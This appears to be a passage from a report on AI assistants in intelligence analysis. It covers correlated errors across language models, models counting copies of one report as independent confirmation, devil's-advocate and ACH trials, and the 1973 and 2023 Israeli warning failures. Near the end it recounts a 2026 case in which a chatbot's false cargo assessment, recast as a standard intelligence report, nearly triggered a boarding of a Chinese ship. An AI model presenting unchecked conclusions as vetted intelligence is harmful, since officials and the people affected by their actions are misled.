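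Some results suggest that a view in the documents could influence models at least as much as the user's view. Ma and colleagues gave their models the same evidence either as a reference note or as something the user thought. All four models corrected more mistakes when it came as a reference note. Those notes were accurate, so the models were right to use them, but models might also trust a mistaken assessment in an official format. The 16-point loss that Seo and colleagues measured for an unnamed expert's wrong opinion also suggests this, as does Kim and Torr's account of premises, which requires only that the text assume something, whoever wrote it.

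An assistant should not ignore earlier assessments, because they contain expertise. But an assessment and the reports behind it are partly the same evidence. Suppose a report makes a centrifuge programme three times as likely as the alternative. An assistant that starts from even odds should reach a probability of 75 per cent. If it then counts an assessment based entirely on that report as separate evidence of equal strength, it reaches 90 per cent. The error can be larger in a real file, where the same view may recur in dozens of papers.

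The tests also have right answers or concern matters of taste, while nobody can check the answers to intelligence questions at the time. The theory of Shapira and colleagues implies that models defer more when they are less certain, which would make the problem worse than the quiz results suggest. On the other hand, the assistants that agencies are now adopting are much stronger than most of the models in these experiments, and a file with thousands of reports gives a good model far more to reason from than a trivia question does.

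It would be sensible to have the assistant judge the raw reports before it sees any of the office's own papers, and then explain any difference between its conclusion and theirs. The prevailing hypothesis would then not influence the assistant's first reading, but it could still affect how the reports are collected. An assistant given only the reports that agents supplied before the Iraq war would have inherited the collectors' assumption that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

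## Whether several assistants give several opinions

An agency that distrusts one assistant could ask several the same question and rely on the answer they share. Pfaff's call for several models is a version of this idea. It helps less when the assistants have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same questions, and it doesn't help at all if they always fail together.

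### What another opinion adds

Suppose several judges estimate a quantity with errors of about the same size, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. A ρ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. Averaging n unrelated estimates divides the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by n. If the errors are correlated, averaging divides it only by

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

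which is the effective number of independent judges. Ten judges with ρ = 0.6 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6.

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 10 judges | Any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | at most 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | at most 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | at most 1.7 |

Three judges with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth more than a thousand with a correlation of 0.6. The formula covers only the scatter in the estimates. If all the judges are biased in the same direction, their average is too.

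### One report counted five times

The reports an assistant reads can also be less independent than they look. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a country has a secret weapons plant, and each report of the plant is three times as likely if the plant exists as if it doesn't. Five reports from agents who have no contact with one another raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6 per cent. If four of the five only repeat the first, the odds should be 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

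A summary can make the second case look like the first without including anything false. An agent describes the plant to a case officer. An allied service that has spoken to the same agent passes the story on without naming its source, as happened with Curveball. A daily bulletin mentions the plant, an assessment cites the bulletin, and a briefing note cites the assessment. An assistant then summarises the file as "five documents describe the plant". This is accurate, but a reader who assumes the documents are independent will be almost certain of a claim that has a one in four chance of being wrong. Adding "all from one agent" would prevent the mistake.

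Some models also mistake copies of a report for independent confirmation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models to judge claims about invented people, so the models had to rely almost entirely on the news reports in the prompt. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6 per cent of the false claims after one report and 71 per cent after three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4, a somewhat larger model, acceptance rose from 21 to 90 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93 per cent of the false claims after a single report.

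Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, accepted 76 per cent of false claims after three reprints. When the prompt added that all the reports came from one wire story, it accepted none. A table showing where each report came from worked almost as well. The two small models did not change significantly when they read the same note about the wire story. A strong assistant can therefore discount copies if it knows their origin, but it does so less reliably when the copies differ in wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim after three differently worded reports, and 36 per cent when told they were rewrites of one story.

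*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating information could reverse models' usual preference for credible sources, and that instructions in the prompt did not sufficiently correct this.

Filtering out copies before the model sees them works better, as long as the copies are recognisable. When Metales and colleagues showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, its acceptance of planted false claims fell from about 60 per cent to 9 per cent. Their software compared wording and caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints, but it caught none of the rewrites when three language models each rewrote 200 articles. A second test, which checked whether a later article added any new names, caught most of the AI rewrites but only 17 per cent of ordinary articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one.

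Agencies can record a report's origin when it arrives, which gives them an advantage over newsrooms. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summariser that ties each claim to a passage in a document before it writes anything, then merges equivalent claims and keeps all their passages. An analyst could then open all five documents about the plant, but the summariser would not show that one agent was the source of all five unless the documents included that information.

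### How often models fail together

The largest comparison of model errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

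Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even after accounting for whether the models shared a developer. The questions may explain part of this, since a strong model mainly misses those with an unusually tempting wrong option. The pattern still matters to an intelligence service, because a consensus error is usually a tempting answer too.

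These figures measure whether models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer, which is different from the ρ in the formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

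Kohli also estimates that panels of people are equivalent to four to six independent judges. That comparison is weak, because it comes from a simulation that drew answers at random from the pool of 100 people. Analysts who share an office, a training course and a set of files are probably much more alike.

The average correlation can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to how often each pair failed together predicted that all would fail on only 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems are a small sample, but no vote or selection among the models could have solved any of them. On graduate-level science questions, total failure was more common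 when models had to write their own answers, as intelligence questions usually require, than when they chose from a list. This is probably in part because at least one model will usually guess the right option from a list.

Forecasting is the task closest to an analyst's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 events from the prediction site Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This figure is too high to use in the formula because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Two people who gave random probabilities between 45 and 55 per cent would both be wrong by about 50 percentage points in the same direction each time, so their errors would correlate almost perfectly even though their guesses were unrelated. The paper's more useful finding is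 that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points.

### Open questions and narrower reasoning

An analyst may want a list of possible explanations more than a verdict. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 responses per model to each request, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Responses from different models were on average 71 to 82 per cent similar. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and less often that it is a weaver.

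*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that this score exaggerates the sameness. Two answers to the same request that express different ideas already score about 70 per cent, because they share a subject and a style. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison either, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Some convergence remained after correcting for the shared subject and style. Pairs of answers passed the study's threshold for strong similarity two to three times as often as pairs known to contain different ideas. In a newer set of 15 models, 80 per cent of responses used the river, but the rest included many rarer images. If explanations of a troop movement follow the same pattern, asking five models for the most likely explanation will mostly produce the same answer five times, while reading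 many responses from each could turn up a rarer one.

Similar output might also make people think alike. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues that models favour common patterns in their training data, that users absorb these patterns, and that the resulting text trains later models. The article is an opinion piece that reviews other people's experiments. In some of these, people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but the ideas were more alike from person to person. In another, people who wrote with a model built to favour one side of an issue moved towards that side in a later survey.

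The evidence on reasoning itself is thinner. Sourati and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4o had to sort vehicles by a rule that had a few exceptions. Reasoning step by step made it four times slower to learn the right labels, because it kept applying the rule to the exceptions. Dehghani told Defense One, in *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, that this style of reasoning could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that is "essential for identifying rare exceptions". None of the experiments tested analysts, and the vehicle test shows how a model learns, which may differ from what a person learns by working with one. Written steps also have an advantage over intuition because a colleague can check them. The findings on ideas are more relevant to intelligence work, because even if each analyst gets a better list of hypotheses, the office as a whole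 may consider fewer.

### What makes an agency's assistants alike

Using a single supplier is the most visible cause of shared errors. According to Defense One, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, has said he worries about depending on one untrustworthy tool, mainly because a rogue developer might tamper with it. Buying from several suppliers reduces that danger but does much less about errors that the suppliers' models share.

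A shared search index could matter more than a shared model. In a hypothetical agency, three assistants from different developers each misread the evidence one time in ten, independently of one another. They all use an index that fails to return the decisive report one time in five, and without that report they all reach the wrong answer. All three will be wrong together about 20 per cent of the time. If each had its own index, with independent gaps, that would fall to about 2 per cent.

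Finished assessments are another shared influence, because every assistant that uses them as reference material starts from the office's prevailing hypothesis. AI drafts add to the problem when assistants later treat them as evidence. An assistant may count a draft and the report behind it as separate sources, as it may with the office's own papers, and the paper it then writes gives the next assistant a third version to count. Because each assistant rewords the story, software that looks for copied text would probably miss the connection.

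Medical records offer a partial comparison. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) traced redundancy in AI-generated records to two design choices: copying source text into every output and generating free text for many separate items. When the same models wrote one summary per patient without copying source text, the summaries had almost no redundancy. An agency could similarly keep one current record per source and label AI drafts so that searches for evidence exclude them.

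### Which remedies add independence

Rewording a request mostly varies the wording of the answers. In Kohli's experiment, new phrasing and a higher temperature (a setting that makes output more random) left the nine models worth about 2.2 judges, and asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to avoid whatever most models would write. The best of them more than tripled the spread of the responses by one measure, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Five "personas" running on one model are therefore a poor substitute for five analysts. Rewording can still correct a bias in the question by removing a leading premise, but this does not create a second opinion.

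Different models add some independence, though less than their brand names suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared 15 open models by reading from their internal activity whether they treated a claim as true. By one method, pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 within a family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and by another method it rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues explain this with a formula for the joint rate,

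p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. If both rates are 20 per cent, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint rate from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. If the less similar model is also less accurate and accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the joint rate is 9.5 per cent and most of the benefit disappears. An agency should therefore choose a second model by measuring its errors. Chen found that a varied group of models did beat a similar group when their quality was equal.

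Several models are more useful for finding alternative answers than for voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time and the best single model 90 per cent, but at least one model was right on 98 per cent of the questions. A vote discards a correct answer that only a minority gave, while an analyst who reads every answer will see it, though without knowing which one is right. Kohli's panel was right 91 per cent of the time when unanimous and 63 per cent when any model dissented, so disagreement among assistants is a good reason to look harder at a question.

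Giving assistants different document sets can make their opinions more independent, because the evidence differs as well as the assistant. This works only if the sets come from different sources. Dividing the Defense HUMINT Service's almost 100 Curveball reports among three assistants would have produced three opinions based on one man's claims. Each assistant also sees less of the evidence, so its answer may be worse, and someone has to combine the answers without counting any source twice.

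Withholding earlier assessments until the assistant has judged the raw reports, as suggested in the previous section, removes one shared influence, but not the views that the models learned in training. If the prevailing hypothesis is also the conventional opinion in newspapers and journals, assistants may reproduce it even when they have seen only the raw reports.

Recording human estimates before anyone sees the machine's could add the most independent judgment. A tenth model with the same correlation would raise Kohli's panel from 2.18 effective judges to 2.21. A person of equal accuracy whose errors were unrelated to the models' would add one full effective judge, provided the agency weighed that opinion separately instead of counting it as one vote in ten. Real analysts would add less, because they read the same reports and models learn from human writing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI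 Collaboration* (2026) describes a further loss from "correlation neglect", in which a person takes an assistant's agreement as independent support although both relied on the same information. Recording the estimate first does not prevent this error, but it stops the assistant from shaping the person's opinion and then appearing to confirm it.

There is little direct evidence for having analysts record their estimates before they consult an assistant. In the 2025 preprint of their article, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani cite a study in which people who wrote essays on their own before consulting a model showed stronger brain engagement and felt more ownership of the work, but this finding does not concern the accuracy of their judgement. The case for recording estimates first therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic, which also requires analysts to write their estimates separately from one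 another. Once the outcomes of enough questions are known, the agency can use these records to calculate how strongly the errors of its own analysts and assistants are correlated.

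## Whether assigned dissent and structured techniques have worked among people

Intelligence services assigned people to disagree decades before language models could do it. A red-team assistant would use two of their methods, structured analytic techniques and the devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing hypothesis whatever their own view. Psychologists have tested both in experiments.

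### An American advocate that never took office

William Colby had been Director of Central Intelligence for about a month when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. That autumn he told Henry Kissinger that the agencies needed to build an "automatic challenge" to the consensus into their analysis. In December his staff recommended a challenge mechanism outside the agencies. They hoped it would help analysts who had watched a confrontation for so long that they no longer noticed danger, and colleagues who kept reinforcing one another's views.

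General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, began experimenting at once. In January 1974 he had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and within the year the staff had tried the role three times. Graham thought it might help most with estimates that the agencies had approved unanimously year after year. An annex could set out the opposing case, clearly labelled as artificial.

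The full proposal took until November 1974. Its drafters interviewed the managers who would have to work with an advocate, and most of them disliked the idea. They thought that analysts should challenge each other early in the drafting, and that many papers' deadlines were too short for a formal debate. Some objected that a role-player drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. One officer asked what policymakers could do with a dissent that the agencies had no grounds for accepting.

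George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, titled his reply "Devilish Advocacy". He accepted that "majorities are sometimes wrong", but thought it rash and insulting to the analysts to assume that they always are. Richard Shryock, who had run the post-mortem on the war, preferred a more modest arrangement in which someone would remind analysts of what they might have overlooked. This person would be useful because he did not share their preconceptions or read all the current reporting.

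In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise under which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. No known record shows that Colby acted on it. The proposal's drafters had already noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to affect their work.

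The idea returned after another failure. Two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, George Tenet ordered the CIA to create a "red cell" to write unconventional papers that would provoke thought. The agency therefore had such a unit a year before the Iraq estimate, yet the Senate committee found that nobody had used a red team or a devil's advocate to test the judgements on Iraq's weapons.

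### The Israeli office and October 2023

In 1974 Israeli military intelligence created a permanent review department to check and contradict the assessments of other branches, according to Al Majalla. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turned out to be true. Its head can write directly to military and political leaders and speaks at the intelligence branch's assessment meetings. This access removes one obstacle of 1973, when a superior could keep Lieutenant Siman-Tov's argument from reaching headquarters.

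On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and abducting 251. The prevailing hypothesis in Israel had been that Hamas feared a war and wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a television report, describes four times that the head of the review office challenged that hypothesis. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because its strategic position was changing as Israel moved closer to relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority recovered. He sent notes to decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and made the case at an annual assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence on 27 September.

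The officer gave this account in a letter written two months after the attack, when he had strong reason to stress that he had been right. But so many people had received the notes that a false claim about them would have been easy to expose. A more important limitation is that, in the quoted passages, he predicted a confrontation but did not describe a mass invasion, so a reader could have agreed with him and prepared only for rocket fire.

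Someone else, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had seen what form the attack might take. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email from this officer, "Sergeant V", who told senior intelligence officers in late September or early October that Hamas's plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel had replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Israeli intelligence had a report on Hamas's attack plan, known as "Jericho Wall". Ynetnews reports that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of it two weeks after the war began, although he had previously headed both military intelligence and the command responsible for Gaza.

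So there was dissent, and much of it was right. The official advocate could reach the country's leaders, but he argued from political trends, which a confident reader could easily interpret differently. The sergeant had more specific evidence but lacked the advocate's access. The two arguments seem never to have appeared in the same paper, where the sergeant's evidence could have supported the advocate's conclusion.

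General vigilance did not help either. Two weeks before the attack, as the fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 war approached, the commander of Unit 8200 circulated a letter warning that the same error could recur, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). Analysts cannot tell from such a warning which of their current assumptions to doubt.

The military published a summary of its own inquiry in February 2025. The German broadcaster DW reported that one of the main findings was that the intelligence services had greatly underestimated Hamas for years, and quoted an official who told journalists, "We did not even imagine such a scenario". That could have been true only of the leadership, since the sergeant had warned of the plan.

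A second panel, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. In its official summary of November 2025, the panel concluded that the cause was not a lack of information and that, with proper analysis, the direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" (quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*). Israel National News reports that the panel recommended that the intelligence directorate make early warning a top priority. According to DW, the army then released several former commanders from reserve duty, including a former head of intelligence.

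These findings come from the army's investigation of itself. It has published only a small part of the Turgeman panel's work, and the panel gave its conclusions about responsibility orally, according to Ynetnews' *Between accountability and absurdity*. The first inquiries also left out the reports since 2018 that had outlined Hamas's intention to attack. In late 2025 the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate how the army had handled those reports, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel*. They matter most for the question of dissent because their history could show who read the warnings and why those readers rejected them.

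One disaster cannot show that the Israeli office is useless. Its objections may have corrected an assessment in some earlier year without the public hearing of it, because no war followed. But its head's job is to disagree, so readers learn less from the fact that he disagrees than they could from the fact that the sergeant did.

### Assigned and authentic dissent in the laboratory

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry since 1969. In dialectical inquiry, a group debates plans built on opposing assumptions. Devil's advocacy did better in the experiments, which mostly used student groups, while the case and field studies, mostly with practising managers, support dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad adds that leaders played a part in the field studies but not in the experiments. The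 experiments therefore provide little evidence about advocates who have to contradict their boss.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). This is encouraging, but it compares assigned dissent only with having no advocate. An agency also needs to know whether assigned dissent works as well as authentic dissent, which comes from someone who believes the minority view.

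The psychologist Charlan Nemeth designed experiments to test assigned dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which participants considered a compensation case. Each participant saw arguments that seemed to come from the rest of the group but that the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others also favoured low compensation. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. In some groups this dissenter appeared to believe the argument, and in others the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in their effect had to come from what the participant believed about the dissenter. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers separated original ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

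Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier study the assigned advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. Participants in that study did not know what the advocate really believed, which might have explained the result. The researchers therefore compared an authentic dissenter, whom nobody had assigned, with three kinds of advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. Judged by the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced, the authentic dissenter did better than all three, even the advocate known to agree with the assigned position, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect.

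Nemeth's explanation, in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. A sincere opponent may change your mind or their own, so both sides have to think about their answers. A role-player will do neither, so the group can reply to each point and conclude that it has considered the alternative.

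A hypothetical calculation shows how this could make a group overconfident. Suppose an office is 80 per cent sure of an assessment, and a serious challenge would expose half of all wrong assessments and mistakenly overturn one in ten right ones. If the assessment survives such a challenge, the office can reasonably be 88 per cent sure of it. But if the office would have dismissed the advocate's points in any case, the assessment's survival is not evidence, and the office should remain 80 per cent sure. If it mistakes the exercise for a serious challenge, it will be eight percentage points too confident.

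Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are mostly compatible, since an assigned advocate can be better than none but worse than someone who really holds the dissenting view. De Dreu and Weingart also cite a study in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began. The earlier finding that advocates strengthen people's original views is harder to reconcile with Schwenk's, although people who think of more arguments for their view don't necessarily judge worse. Much of this evidence comes from short tasks in which no superior was present and participants' careers were not at stake.

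An intelligence service should look for people who already disagree before assigning someone to disagree. On the eve of the 1973 war, Israel's research department could have reported, without a devil's advocate, that most of its own senior experts expected an attack.

### Trials of ACH with analysts

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) takes less courage, because a written procedure prompts the challenge. Two papers report on the same trial of ACH, with 50 British analysts who had an average of 14 months' experience. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) measured how accurate the analysts' probabilities were. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) studied how they reached them. Half the analysts, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it. The others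 worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, along with how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the twelve facts alone | Correct probability |
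|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

An analyst who forgot the tribes' sizes could therefore put the least likely tribe first. ACH has no step for such base rates, which are the probabilities that apply before any specific evidence arrives. The results of the trial were as follows:

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
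|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Used the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

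ACH did not improve accuracy. The ACH group made larger errors, but the difference could be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that ACH failed to help than that it did harm. Both groups did poorly even though the problem included all the information they needed. They still did better than random numbers, which would have been off by 33 points on average.

The technique did help analysts recognise diagnostic evidence. Their ratings of each fact's usefulness correlated at 0.68 with its real value, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But analysts in the ACH group who rated the facts well did not give noticeably better probabilities. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the final step loses the benefit of the earlier ones, because it reduces the evidence to a rough count of points against each hypothesis. However, only 5 of the 25 analysts followed that step as taught and relied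 solely on contrary evidence, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides.

Mandel and colleagues then corrected the analysts' answers statistically. The first correction makes the probabilities add up to 100 per cent while changing them as little as possible. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, so the correction takes five points from each. Across all the analysts, this reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a total improvement of 61 per cent. Averaging the answers of groups of three achieved most of the benefit of averaging all 50.

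These gains are less impressive than they look, because Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error in random numbers by a similar amount. Random answers average out at 25 per cent for each tribe, and someone who answered 25 per cent for all four would have been wrong by about 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst even after the first correction. The full group's error was smaller still, at 9 points, and averaging put the tribes in a more accurate order only when the answers came from real analysts, so the group did have some knowledge that individual answers obscured. But averaging would not have corrected the belief in Iraq's weapons that analysts shared in 2002.

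Martha Whitesmith ran a trial in 2016 with material closer to real intelligence work, a disguised version of the case that Iraq had biological and nuclear weapons. *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) reports that the version of ACH then taught to British analysts did not significantly reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. The trial had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so a modest one remains possible.

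*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, an earlier and smaller trial, found that people's existing beliefs affected how they assessed new evidence. Dhami and colleagues recount that ACH reduced this bias in participants without analytic experience but not in those with it, partly because the experienced participants were less biased to begin with.

### Whether short trials are a fair test

Defenders of structured techniques say the techniques are meant to make analysis transparent as well as accurate. They can also object that the techniques are meant for ambiguous questions that analysts study for months, so a puzzle with exact percentages, solved in half a day by people who have just learned the method, is a poor test.

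Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. This is a good answer about weighing evidence but a weaker one about searching for hypotheses, because the trial supplied all four hypotheses and 48 of the 50 analysts listed them. The trial therefore could not show whether ACH would lead anyone to add a missing explanation, such as a limited war in 1973 or a bluff in 2002, and defenders of ACH still need evidence that it does.

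The study did partly test the claim about transparency. More analysts in the ACH group wrote down all the evidence (23 of 25, against 17), and far more tested their assumptions, so a reviewer would have had more to examine. But nine analysts in the ACH group reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently to every item. A reviewer who checked those matrices would often not have seen the reasoning behind the conclusion.

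### From people to machines

Some of these weaknesses would affect any user, even a model that followed every step perfectly, because ACH has no step for base rates and ends in a rough count. An assistant should therefore estimate probabilities explicitly, including the starting odds, as in the earlier matrix for the aluminium tubes. Software can also easily make probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Averaging estimates will probably help less with models than with people, because models' errors are correlated.

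The inconsistency may be easier to fix, because a program can apply the same scoring rule to every cell of a large matrix. An agency would still have to check that the assistant's conclusion follows from its matrix, as it should for a human analyst.

The institutional lessons should apply to AI assistants almost unchanged. Managers who prefer a harmless advocate can choose a harmless assistant, and the officer's question about dissent that nobody has grounds for accepting applies at least as strongly when software writes the dissent. The Israeli advocate's notes reached the right people in 2023, so delivering more objections faster would not have solved the main problem. An agency could require the responsible office to answer each serious objection in writing and cite its evidence. An assistant with access to the advocate's notes and the sergeant's emails could also have presented them together,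 which would have made the objection harder to dismiss.

Nemeth's findings are the hardest to apply to AI assistants, because they depend on what listeners believe about the speaker. Analysts might assume that a model is always playing a role and dismiss it more readily than they would a colleague. Or they might take it more seriously because it has no rank to protect or reputation to build. Experiments on human dissenters can't establish which is true. An agency could still have its assistant search drafts, footnotes and recorded estimates for authentic dissent, and then ask the analysts who already disagree to make the case themselves.

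## How analysts respond to what an assistant tells them

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It shows that an assistant's mistake can lead to preparations for a military operation when the people who receive it do not know where it came from.

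### The report about the Chinese ship

Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, recounts the events as CNN's sources described them. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to examine it. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly tied the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had AI rewrite this finding as a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.

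Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials did not examine the report more closely until just before the operation, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation did not go ahead.

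CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the cargo posed any threat. It is also unclear which AI system the analyst used, and whether it was a commercial product or built for the government. A single anonymous source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

This was a different kind of error from those of 1973 and 2002. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any office had long believed the ship was carrying nuclear components, so the chatbot had no consensus to reinforce. The report's format gave the chatbot's unchecked output authority, because people who receive a standard intelligence report expect that an analyst has weighed the sources. The officials evidently had to investigate before they learned that a chatbot had supplied the central claim.

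They caught the mistake because they were about to act on it. Most intelligence reports never lead to a boarding party, so the same claim in a background paper might have stayed in the files for later analysts and assistants to cite.

The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had published a strategy for giving all three million of the department's personnel access to leading AI models. Careful procedures in one command therefore do little to protect it from a faulty report from another.

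### Accepting a wrong answer

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output with less checking than its reliability calls for. Shaw and Nave (2026) measured it in three experiments at the Wharton School, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They call its extreme form "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

Participants answered seven questions that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

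The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory. The third tested whether pay and feedback would make 450 online participants more careful. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

| Share of correct answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
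| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

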